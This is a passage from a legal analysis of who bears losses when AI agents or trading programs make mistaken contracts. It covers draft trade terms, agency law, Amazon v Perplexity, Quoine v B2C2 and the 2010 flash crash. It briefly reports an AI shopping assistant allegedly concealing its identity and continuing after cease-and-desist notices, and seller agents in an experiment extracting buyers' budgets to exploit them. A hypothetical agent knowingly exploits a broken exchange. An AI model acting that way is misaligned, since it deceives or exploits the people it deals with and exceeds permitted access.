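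Under the terms, as under Article 7, the legal effects of an agent's action fall on the party that uses the agent. The parties can make an exception for an "unexpected outcome", for which the draft offers three definitions. To see how the definitions differ, suppose the framework contract allows orders of up to 5,000 sacks, the bakery set its own agent a limit of 500, and the agent ordered 4,000.

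| Definition | An outcome is unexpected if | The order for 4,000 sacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | it falls outside the parameters or purposes stated in the contract | Not unexpected, because the contract allows 5,000 |
| B | it was not reasonable for the parties to expect it, given the system and its permitted purposes | Probably unexpected, if the bakery always buys about 400 |
| C | it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Unexpected, because the bakery set a limit of 500 |

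Definition A is the easiest to apply, since both firms can read the contract. Definition C depends on a setting inside the bakery's system that the mill may never have seen. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also point out that Definition C works only if the system lets the user set parameters.

The draft then gives four options for what follows from an unexpected outcome. They divide the loss quite differently.

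| Option | What the user must do | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | The counterparty |
| B | Object promptly, so that both parties can review the action | The user, unless the counterparty agrees to release it |
| C | Give prompt notice that it refuses the action, or that it accepts it | The counterparty if the user refuses, the user if it accepts |
| D | Give prompt notice that it refuses the action | The counterparty if the notice is prompt, otherwise the user |

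Option B uses its own test of what the user could reasonably expect, so it can work without any of the three definitions. It gives the user little more than a right to ask, because the mill can refuse. Options C and D are similar but differ when the user stays silent. Under Option D, a user that misses the deadline must perform the contract. Option C requires the user to give notice either way but states no consequence for failing to do so, which could lead to another dispute.

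Option C also lets the user speculate. If flour rises to €25 the day after the mistaken order, the bakery can confirm the order and keep 4,000 sacks at €21. If flour falls to €18, it can reject the order. The mill bears the price change in both cases. The only limit is that notice must be prompt, and the draft doesn't define "prompt". Where prices move hourly, the parties would do well to agree on a specific deadline.

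The draft is meant to reflect the substance of the Model Law, but on this point it favors the user much more. Article 8 protects the bakery only if the mill knew or should have known that something was wrong. Options A, C and D have no such condition. Under definition C and option A together, the mill would lose the sale because the bakery's agent had exceeded a limit that the mill could not have discovered. Two firms that buy from and sell to each other might accept this, because each would benefit about as often as it lost. A mill that only sells would usually do better with Article 8 or option B.

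Other terms move some of the risk back. Each party must set up its system to follow any parameters in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. If the bakery set its agent's limit wrongly, the mill would have a claim for breach of that warranty. The contract can also name the systems that each party may use. Under one version of this term, a party that uses any other system must compensate the counterparty for its losses and can lose the exception for unexpected outcomes.

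The draft has no term on logs or proof. This is a serious gap, because each definition depends on facts that somebody has to establish. Under definition C, the bakery wins if its agent's limit was 500 when the agent sent the order. The best evidence is the bakery's own settings, but with €84,000 at stake, the bakery has a motive to change them afterwards. Option B has the parties review the agent's action together, but doesn't require either to show the other any records. Firms that adopt these terms would need to add their own clauses on which records each side keeps, for how long, and who must prove what.

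### Are AI agents agents in law?

Both the Model Law and the draft terms treat the AI agent as equipment. A lawyer might instead ask whether the agent had authority, as one would for a human purchasing manager. Agency law has well-developed rules for people who make contracts for others, and *Generative Gap Filling* predicted that the first judge to hear a case about an AI agent's contract would start from those rules.

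Deborah DeMott, a professor at Duke University, argued in 2026 that AI agents are instruments of their users, not agents in the legal sense. DeMott was the reporter, or chief drafter, of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the field, which had already taken this position on computer programs. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody foresaw, the consequences for its user are the same as for any other faulty tool. Agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty and obedience, and can be sued for breaching either duty. Software can't consent or pay damages. UNCITRAL also describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, and it avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in the Model Law because they might suggest otherwise.

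Samir Chopra and Laurence White made perhaps the best case for the opposing view in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argued that treating software as a tool works badly once the software has real discretion, because the user is then liable for everything it does, however strange, unless some exception applies. Under agency law, the user would be the principal, and a contract would bind the principal only if it had actually permitted the contract or its own conduct had led the other party reasonably to believe that it had, which lawyers call apparent authority. They did not think the software had to become a legal person first, and pointed to Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality but could make contracts that bound their owners.

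In the flour case, the two theories mostly lead to the same result. The bakery's agent had no actual authority to buy 4,000 sacks, but the bakery had used the agent to order flour every week, which led the mill to believe that the agent could buy roughly the usual amount. The mill had no such grounds to believe that the agent could buy ten times as much, so the bakery is not bound, as it probably would not be under Article 8. If this had been the bakery's first order, the mill would have had no reason to think 4,000 sacks was too many, and the bakery would have to honour the order under both theories.

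The two approaches differ when the evidence is poor. Under agency law, someone who wants to hold a principal to an agent's contract normally has to prove the agent's authority, so the mill would carry the burden. The Model Law treats the order as the bakery's from the start, and the bakery has to prove that an exception applies. If nobody can establish what the mill should have noticed, the mill loses under agency law and the bakery loses under the Model Law.

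Agency law also has a remedy that doesn't transfer easily to software. A human agent who exceeds their authority is usually liable to the counterparty, because by acting they implied that they had the authority. An AI agent has no money, so if the law treated it as an agent and released the bakery, the mill would have nobody to claim from unless the law also made the provider liable. This is a good reason to prefer DeMott's view for ordinary trade between firms. The bakery chose the agent and could have capped its orders, and the mill usually had no say in either. DeMott's view also fits the existing statutes better, whereas Chopra and White were mainly arguing about what the law should become.

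### Amazon v Perplexity

A US appeals court has considered a similar question about who acts when an AI agent shops, though not in a contract case. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on Amazon's lawsuit over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose built-in Assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal statute that prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorization, and made a parallel claim under California law (SCC Online, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes Amazon's complaint that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Amazon also alleged that the Assistant's requests resembled ordinary browsing and continued after several cease-and-desist notices (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

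Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March, but stays pending the appeal kept it from ever taking effect. The district judge distinguished the customers' consent from Amazon's, because the customers had let the Assistant into their accounts but Amazon had not. The main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which, as Jones Day explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have given that party their passwords.

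The appeals court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it did not reach that question. In a passage reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the court explained that the Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The court observed that the Assistant cannot operate wholly independently and relies on both the user's direction and those instructions. The statute, in its reading, "contemplates access by a person", and the court concluded that this person was the user, not Perplexity. It therefore vacated the injunction and returned the case to the lower court. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to apply the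 statute to such tools.

Like DeMott, the court treats the user as the one who acts and the software as the means. But as ZwillGen points out, the court did not decide whether the access was unauthorized, whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 loss that the statute requires, or whether a developer can be liable in tort for its agent. It also did not rule out that a developer might control some other agent so closely that the developer itself accesses the site. JOLT Digest also reads the decision as resting on the access element alone. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court judged only whether Amazon was likely to succeed. A court deciding whether the bakery must honour its agent's order could cite the case for the general idea that the user acts through the software, but the ruling does not address offers, mistakes or what the mill should have known.

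### Recourse against the provider

If the bakery has to compensate the mill, it will probably try to recover the loss from the provider of its agent. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, although UNCITRAL recognises that firms increasingly use systems that outsiders design and run. The draft terms by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner deal only with the trading parties. In 2025 the European Law Institute adopted model rules that cover the contract for supplying an AI assistant, but those are for consumer contracts.

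The bakery's first claim would be under its contract with the provider, and it faces two obstacles. First, the bakery must show a breach. A provider that promises reasonable care has not necessarily broken its promise when an agent makes one mistake in a hundred orders, particularly if the manual warned of such mistakes. Second, software contracts commonly limit liability, often to a year's fees. If the bakery pays €300 a month, it could recover at most €3,600 of a €12,000 loss under such a cap. Courts can sometimes set these clauses aside, even between businesses. English law requires many exclusions in standard terms to be reasonable, and German courts also review standard terms between firms for unfairness.

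A claim in negligence doesn't depend on the contract's definition of breach, but a well-drafted liability cap will usually cover negligence too. English, American and German law also restrict claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. There are exceptions, such as when a professional took on responsibility for advice, but a software supplier's ordinary dealings with a customer don't easily fit them.

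The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems at first to avoid these limits. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases the court may presume that the product was defective. The bakery would want these advantages in a dispute about a model that nobody can fully explain.

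The bakery cannot claim under the directive, because it is a company and only natural persons can claim. The directive also covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property (other than the product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes), and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. Having to pay for 3,600 unwanted sacks is none of these. The traveller in Wagman's example, whose agent booked nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, could not claim either, because the traveller lost only money. A householder could claim for a kitchen burnt in a fire that started when a faulty agent overheated the oven.

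A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove causation and obtain evidence in fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The bakery therefore has to prove under national law that the provider's software caused the error, rather than the bakery's own instruction or a fault in its ordering system. Much of the evidence will be in the provider's logs. English and American courts have fairly broad powers to order a party to hand over such records, but in Germany the bakery would generally have to identify the documents it wanted and explain why they mattered.

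## Quoine v B2C2: two programs trade at a mistaken price

*Quoine v B2C2* is a Singapore case about what a firm knows when only its software handles a deal. It arose from cryptocurrency trades that two programs made late one evening in April 2017. Judge Simon Thorley found the facts at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court (*B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*, 2019). On appeal, four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the trades were binding (*Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020). The fifth, Lord Mance, formerly of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine undo them. Neither program was an AI agent, and the majority's reasoning depends on the fact that both followed fixed rules.

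### The trades of 19 April 2017

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where users traded cryptocurrencies with each other. It also traded there as a market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell so that others can always find someone to trade with. Quoine made about 98 percent of the exchange's market-making trades. Its program set prices based on those at four outside exchanges.

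On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords on several critical systems but forgot to update this program. The program stopped receiving outside data and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have warned staff was off. Over the next six days, other users gradually filled the remaining orders, and by late on 19 April very few were left.

The shortage affected two users, a firm called Pulsar and a Mr Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. To check whether borrowers could repay, the exchange continually calculated what it would cost to buy back the ether at current prices. With so few offers, the calculation showed that both accounts were short of collateral, so the exchange began buying ether for them at the best price available. Pulsar's purchases started at 11:31 pm, when the going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. They used up Quoine's old orders,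 the most expensive at 0.04233 bitcoin, and then other traders' orders priced between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin.

The next cheapest offers came from B2C2, an English market maker that traded on 15 exchanges. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software. The software normally based its prices on the 20 best prices on each side of an exchange's order book, and would have stopped working if the book was empty. Boonen therefore made it always add its own fallback prices, which the judgments call "deep prices". He first set the fallback price for selling ether close to infinity, then at the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin, and in June 2016 lowered it to 10, partly because an exchange might reject a higher price. Boonen testified that he wanted prices B2C2 "would not regret" if somebody accepted them.

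At 11:52 pm, B2C2's software offered ether at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin each. Within two minutes, it had sold 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, about 250 times the going rate, in seven trades (by Thorley and Mance's count; the majority on appeal counted 13). B2C2 gave up about $15,000 of ether and received about $3.7 million of bitcoin, at the dollar values its software used for internal limits. Pulsar's account held only 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because it did not check balances before a forced purchase.

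### Why Quoine could not cancel the trades

The next day, Quoine's chief technology officer, strongly encouraged by Pulsar, cancelled the trades, took back the bitcoin and returned the ether. B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms made an order "irreversible" once the exchange had filled it and notified the user.

Quoine relied on a risk statement, posted on its website four weeks before the trades, that reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine had not told users that its terms had changed, and the document looked like a summary of risks. The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal thought that the clause would not have helped Quoine even if it had been part of the contract, because it covered cases where a system failure produced a price the user had not intended, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly what Boonen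 programmed it to quote.

Quoine also asked the courts to imply a right to cancel abnormal trades. They refused, because such a right would contradict the word "irreversible". Many exchanges have express rules for cancelling erroneous trades. Quoine offered evidence of these rules, but Thorley excluded it because Quoine had no such rule itself. Quoine might have avoided the lawsuit if it had added a clause like this and properly notified users.

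B2C2 also claimed that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for it. Thorley agreed, but the Court of Appeal found no intention to create a trust and left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust. The Singapore High Court later held in *ByBit Fintech v Ho Kai Xin* (2023) that a cryptocurrency can be held on trust. That decision concerns property and does not affect the rules on mistake.

Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were not valid contracts. Both courts held that the contracts were directly between B2C2 and the two borrowers, so any mistake had to be the borrowers'. The Court of Appeal assumed, without deciding, that Quoine could rely on the borrowers' mistake.

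### How the court learned what the programs had done

The evidence was better than in the flour dispute because both sides had traded on one platform and nobody challenged its record of the trades. A printout listed the forced purchases with each trader's number, so Thorley could trace the price rise order by order. The parties agreed that Quoine's program had stopped working after 13 April, and they agreed on when the exchange had found the borrowers short of collateral. Their experts also agreed on how B2C2's software set prices.

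The trial corrected two important errors in an early account of the facts, in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2018). That account dated Quoine's fault to the evening of 19 April, six days too late, and attributed the forced purchases to B2C2's orders, which actually arrived when the purchases were already under way. The second correction helped B2C2 considerably, because it showed that B2C2 had not caused the event from which it profited.

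B2C2 was reluctant to reveal how its software worked. At first it said only that the software quoted higher prices when there were few other orders, and did not explain the choice of 10 bitcoin. When Quoine asked for the program's documents, B2C2 objected that they were highly confidential and proposed a single expert appointed by the court. Thorley refused. Instead, B2C2 was to commission a report from an independent expert. Quoine would get a redacted copy, and its lawyers would get the full text on condition that they kept it from their client. Quoine later brought in its own expert, who also examined the software.

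The experts could test the software because it was largely deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. Quoine's expert ran a simulation with both fallback prices. The software sent the order to sell ether at 10 bitcoin but blocked the matching order to buy ether very cheaply because it was too small. He argued that a purely defensive design would not have been so lopsided.

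The main dispute was over Boonen's motives. Quoine's expert suspected that B2C2 had changed its software on 13 April, the day of Quoine's fault, so that it would quote more often. He did not have full details of that day's changes and conceded that he could not be certain. B2C2's expert analysed the order data and concluded that the frequency had stayed the same. Thorley accepted this, and also believed Boonen's testimony that he knew nothing of the fault until after the trades. A complete, dated history of the software's settings would probably have settled the question of quoting frequency without competing expert evidence.

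### The majority's test: what did the programmer know?

Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken and the other party knew. At common law, the mistake must be about a term of the contract, such as the price, and the other party must have known of it or deliberately ignored the obvious. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed. The second version comes from equity, a more flexible body of rules that English judges developed alongside the common law. It applies even if the other party did not know of the mistake but should have, provided that party also behaved unconscionably. The contract then remains in force unless a court sets it aside, which the court can decline to do to protect outsiders.

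A mistake about a term differs from a mistaken assumption. The classic case is *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. Even if the farmer knew that the trainer had misjudged the oats, the trainer had to take them. He could refuse them only if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats.

The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal treated Pulsar and Tomita like the trainer. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, but the orders placed for them were to buy at the best available price, which was 10 bitcoin. The common law claim failed because they were not mistaken about a term of the contract. Singapore courts have not settled whether equity also requires a mistake about a term, so the majority went on to consider what B2C2 knew.

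No person at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were complete. Quoine asked the court to consider what the parties would have known if they had met on a trading floor just before the deal. The majority rejected this as artificial, because both sides had chosen to be bound by whatever their programs did and neither had bargained for a chance to review the terms first. Since a deterministic program can only do what its programmer wrote, the majority looked at the programmer's knowledge instead. It asked whether Boonen, when he set the price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

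Boonen's knowledge is relevant from the time he programmed the software until the contract was made. If he had heard about Quoine's fault on 18 April and left the software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted against B2C2.

Thorley found that Boonen did not think a sale at the fallback price could only result from somebody's error, though he would have realised that error was one possible cause. Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in a market with few orders. He thought a sale at that price unlikely and had not considered in any detail how one might happen. Thorley called the programming "opportunistic" but not "sinister", and the majority agreed. At 6:15 on the morning after the trades, B2C2 had emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave this email little weight because it showed only what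 Boonen thought after the contracts were made.

The majority stated its test differently in two consecutive paragraphs. In the first, the programmer must know that *only* a mistaken party would accept the offer. In the second, it is enough to foresee that a mistake *might* arise and to design the program to exploit it. Boonen's state of mind satisfied neither version. But if someone wrote a program to catch other traders' typing errors, and it occasionally found a buyer who really wanted to pay the price, the first version would let the programmer keep the profits from the errors too. The second version is more sensible, since the programmer's purpose is the same whether or not such a buyer turns up.

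### Mance's test: what would a reasonable trader have thought?

Mance agreed that the common law version did not apply. But in equity, he would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error at once. It made no difference to him whether the imagined trader looked before, during or after the trade. Nothing in the wider market explained a price 250 times the usual rate, and Boonen could see this immediately because his firm was connected to 15 exchanges. The 6:15 email, which Thorley's judgment had not mentioned, confirmed it.

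Mance's main criticism of the majority was that it judged the contract without looking at the market on the night of the trade. When two people make a deal at an absurd price, a court naturally considers whether unusual circumstances might explain it. He saw no reason to ignore such circumstances just because computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords", had made the deal.

Quoine had been careless, but Mance did not think this should decide the case, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He preferred equity partly because a court could then protect anyone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in good faith. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of it on nine exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this prevented relief.

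The two tests give different results on the actual facts, though not on all variations of them:

| Facts | Majority | Mance |
|---|---|---|
| The trade as it happened | Binding, because Boonen neither knew of a mistake nor meant to exploit one | Quoine can undo it, because any trader would have seen an error |
| Boonen learns of the fault on 18 April and leaves the software running to profit from it | Quoine could succeed in equity, if equity covers mistaken assumptions | Quoine can undo it |
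| A real shortage drives ether to 10 bitcoin on every exchange | Binding | Binding, because the market explains the price |
| B2C2's software resells all the bitcoin to good-faith buyers before anyone notices | Binding | The court may refuse to undo it |

Mance's test has the practical advantage of needing less evidence. A court could apply it using the order book, the prices on other exchanges and the parties' reactions. The majority's test required the programmer's testimony, access to confidential software and experts on both sides.

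It is less clear how bad a price has to be before a reasonable trader would suspect an error, and Mance did not have to decide. That same night, the exchange bought ether for Pulsar from other traders at up to 1 bitcoin, about 25 times the going rate. A reasonable trader would probably have suspected an error there too, but perhaps not at 0.05 bitcoin. Mance's approach also depends on courts having an equitable power to grant relief for unilateral mistake. Singapore and Australian courts have this power, but English courts probably don't. The majority read the English cases as suggesting, on balance, that equity gives no such relief.

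A good argument for the majority's result, independent of its test, is that Quoine forgot the update, ran its program without a working alert and failed to check balances, and B2C2 could have prevented none of this. But under the majority's test, Quoine would also have lost if the mouse had caused the error. Quoine broke its contract by reversing the trades, so it owed B2C2 damages. The Singapore International Commercial Court declined to make it hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much by 2019 that doing so would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

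### The same trade with a learning agent

Suppose B2C2 had used an AI agent built on a language model. Boonen tells it to keep offering to buy and sell, to limit its holdings of ether and to make a profit, but he sets no fallback price. At 11:52 pm, the agent finds no other sell orders on Quoine's exchange and offers ether at 10 bitcoin. Assume also that the law recognises Pulsar's mistake, so that only B2C2's knowledge matters.

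It is no longer obvious whose knowledge a court should examine under the majority's test. The engineers who trained the model had never thought about the price of ether on Quoine's exchange. Boonen knew what he had told the agent to do, but not that it would ask for 10 bitcoin. The agent might have written in its log that the exchange looks broken and that somebody is being forced to buy at any price. If a court treated that entry as B2C2's knowledge, B2C2 would have done what the doctrine is meant to prevent, but if only human knowledge counts, B2C2 keeps the bitcoin.

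Thorley deliberately left this question open. He expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He quoted a UK judge's view that courts would be able to identify the governing mind of a robot when they had to. Quoine had also argued, citing Chopra and White among others, that programs are the legal agents of their users, but the Singapore International Commercial Court declined to rule on that argument too.

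It is unclear which systems the majority's test covers. The Singapore Court of Appeal described a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and then, as if this were equivalent, as one that cannot develop its own responses. Both descriptions fit B2C2's software. A language model with its randomness switched off gives much the same answer to the same input, but nobody wrote that answer in advance. The second description is the one that matters, because the programmer's knowledge is a useful guide only if the programmer chose the response.

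The majority accepted that a programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the exact one. A court could try to stretch this test by saying Boonen should have known that an agent told to make a profit would take advantage of a broken exchange. But the majority also required an intention to exploit the mistake, and an instruction to make a profit hardly shows that, since almost every trading firm gives its software the same goal.

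The rule about knowledge gained after programming would also leave a firm that supervises its AI agent closely worse off than one that ignores it, when the law should encourage supervision. B2C2 keeps the bitcoin if everyone was asleep at 11:52 pm, but might have lost it if someone there had been watching and let the agent carry on. B2C2's founders monitored trades only from 8 am to 6 pm.

Mance's test works the same way whether a person, a fixed program or a learning agent set the price. It is close to the test in Article 8. Mance's test would be harder to apply where there is no market price for comparison. If two agents negotiate a three-year contract for custom machine parts, a price that looks absurd may reflect a concession on delivery dates or warranties. A court would then need the record of the negotiation to tell whether the price was a mistake or was agreed in exchange for other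 terms.

### Criticism and replies

Two criticisms of Thorley's decision reached the Court of Appeal before it ruled. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik pointed out in 2019 that a firm unaware of a contract cannot know of the other side's mistake when the contract is made. Applied strictly, the doctrine would never help anyone who traded with a program. They also thought it unrealistic to ask whether a programmer knew of a mistake that had not yet happened. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer also noticed that the programmer wrote the code before the contract was made, and suggested treating the programmer's state of mind as continuing for as long as the code stayed the same.

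The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that programmers need not foresee the exact mistake. It is enough that they had that type of mistake in mind, and anything they learn before the contract is made also counts. This answers the logical objection but leaves much of the practical one unanswered. A firm loses only if somebody planned to exploit mistakes or noticed one before the trade was made, and few people will notice one when trades take milliseconds.

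Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, report that most commentators find the appeal court's view of mistake restrictive but disagree about whether that is a fault. Alexander Loke defends limiting the doctrine to mistakes about terms as a natural result of the objective theory of contract. Vincent Ooi would place the risk of software failure on the party that uses the software, except where it would be unreasonable for the counterparty to exploit an obvious mistake. That exception brings Ooi's position fairly close to Mance's.

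Harsimar Dhanoa objects to the focus on programmers. Dhanoa compares the programmer and the trading firm to a lawyer and a client, and argues that the client's knowledge should be what matters, especially when the client has bought a commonly available tool. This made no difference in *Quoine*, because Boonen was both the programmer and a director of the firm. It would matter for the mill, which bought its agent from a provider. The provider's programmers have never heard of the bakery, but the mill's sales manager knows that the bakery usually orders 400 sacks. A court that examined only the programmers' knowledge would overlook the sales manager, who is the person most likely to recognise the mistake.

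### Unconscionability as an alternative

Cheong and Zou argue that the doctrine of mistake becomes less useful as the link between a programmer's intentions and a system's behaviour weakens. They propose relying on unconscionability, under which courts can refuse to let one party benefit from exploiting another. The existing equitable versions in Australia, England and Singapore would need reshaping. Singapore's version is narrow because the claimant must show that the other party exploited an infirmity, such as poverty combined with ignorance, or a serious mental or physical weakness. A trading firm such as Pulsar would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

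Cheong and Zou therefore look to two statutes. The first is section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which can apply to a "system of conduct" without proof that a particular person suffered a disadvantage. The High Court of Australia applied it in *Productivity Partners v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A regulator could use such a rule against a firm whose agent routinely looks for weaker agents to exploit, without reconstructing every bargain.

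The other is section 2-302 of the US Uniform Commercial Code, which lets a court refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract or clause. Many American courts apply it on a sliding scale, so the more one-sided the terms are, the less unfairness the courts require in how the contract was made.

Neither statute would clearly have saved Quoine. On the American scale, a price 250 times the market rate is extremely one-sided, and Pulsar had no say in the forced purchases. But B2C2 did not know that they were forced, and American courts are usually slow to release businesses from bad bargains. The section is also in the part of the Code on sales of goods, so it applies more naturally to flour than to bitcoin. Under the Australian rule, a regulator could point out that B2C2's software regularly sent out orders at the fallback prices. But Thorley found that Boonen meant mainly to protect his firm,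 which would make it hard to call this unconscionable.

The proposal better fits the sellers' agents that, in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, drew out a buyer's budget and priced accordingly. The doctrine of mistake would not help the buyer there, because the buyer's agent was not mistaken about the price. If a firm knowingly used such an agent on thousands of customers, a court could examine the method as a whole, but it would still have to decide when hard bargaining becomes exploitation.

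## The flash crash of 6 May 2010: rebuilding the record and cancelling trades

Quoine had a complete record of its trades but no right to cancel them. After the flash crash of 6 May 2010, by contrast, the US stock exchanges agreed within hours which trades to cancel, under rules that already bound their traders, but regulators needed almost five months to work out what had happened.

Share prices had been falling all day, partly because of worries about Greek debt. In the five minutes before 2:47 pm, New York time, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost another 573 points, or about 5.5 percent. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. Some individual stocks moved much further. One opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010).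 Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, at the time. Much of the trading was between programs, with no person approving each order.

### Combining the records

InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'* reported that more than 19 billion shares in some 7,800 securities changed hands that day. Nobody held a record of all this trading. A single stock could trade on several exchanges and dozens of private venues at once. Stock index futures traded separately in Chicago, under another regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

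The SEC's economists wanted to reconstruct the order book for thousands of stocks. An order book lists the offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet, so it can show whether buyers left before prices fell or afterwards. A list of completed trades cannot show this. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which explains the agency's decision to require a better record, describes the sources its staff had to work with:

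| Source | What it recorded | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue sheets", which brokers supplied on request | Completed trades and customers' names | The time of each trade, unfilled orders, and one consistent name per customer |
| The Order Audit Trail System, run by the brokers' regulator FINRA | Its members' orders and trades | Trading on exchanges, brokers outside FINRA and Nasdaq, market makers' own orders |
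| The exchanges' own audit trails | Orders and trades on one exchange | A common format and customers' names |

SEC staff first tried to combine the audit trails. They could link the trades in a given stock but could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence. For instance, if a broker passed an order to an exchange, both might have recorded it, and staff had to tell one order recorded twice from two similar orders.

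FINRA's system also contained mismatches like the one between the bakery and the mill. One firm reported sending an order that the other never reported receiving. FINRA ran more than 40 billion checks a day and rejected almost 425,000 reports, but it required firms to correct only contradictions within their own reports. Neither firm corrected mismatches between their reports, so a small number of irreconcilable entries stayed in the record permanently.

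The staff eventually combined more than 5.3 billion order-book records from the four exchanges that could supply them. Even a small change to the method took a long time to compute. After nearly five months, they had an accurate picture of an estimated 90 percent of the day's orders and trades. The CFTC had finished a second-by-second analysis of the main futures contract by early July, about three months sooner. Its task was easier because one exchange had handled every order in that contract.

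Timestamps were another difficulty. During the crash, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for many stocks reached the public data feed several seconds late. The data firm Nanex reported that the exchange had stamped these quotes with the time they left its queue, which made old prices look current. The mill's log could mislead in the same way if it recorded the time the mill's agent processed the bakery's withdrawal as the time the message arrived.

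### The official account

The two agencies' staffs published their final report on 30 September 2010. It begins with an asset manager that held a large portfolio of shares and wanted to protect it against a further fall. At 2:32 pm, the firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The report did not name the firm, but Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies it as Waddell & Reed.

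The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The program finished in about 20 minutes. Once in the previous 12 months, the firm had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price.

At first, other traders absorbed the sales. Many were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold positions briefly. At about 2:41 pm, these firms began selling contracts, often to each other, to reduce their holdings. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trading raised the volume, and the asset manager's program, which set its pace by volume, sold faster even though there were few new buyers. The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in under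 five minutes. Traders who profit from price gaps between futures and shares bought the cheaper futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The E-mini's price then began to recover, but many individual stocks kept falling. Trading firms had set their programs to stop after unusually large price moves, and staff were checking whether the prices on their screens were real. With few genuine offers to buy left, orders to sell at any price matched "stub quotes". Much like B2C2's fallback prices, these are placeholder offers, sometimes of a penny a share, that market makers post without expecting anyone to accept them.

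### Challenges to that account

Schapiro and the CFTC's chairman, Gary Gensler, said in a joint statement that the report "identifies what happened" (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). Daly went further and took the report to show that one firm's sale caused the crash.

CME Group (2010), which owns the futures exchange, objected the day after the report was published. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, and that the firm had sold more than half of them while prices were rising. In the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, the firm made less than 5 percent of all sales. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, but these figures count against the simplest version of the story, in which one seller overwhelmed the buyers. They also cast doubt on the report's more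 complicated version, in which surging volume drove the firm's program to sell faster, because the program aimed for 9 percent of volume and fell well short of that during the steepest decline.

Economists who later studied account-level records from the futures exchange found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but probably made it worse. These traders bought from the large sellers, then competed with them to sell, and rapidly passed contracts among themselves until other buyers arrived. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen emphasised a different mechanism, finding that the trading that normally keeps futures and stock funds at matching prices broke down shortly before the crash.

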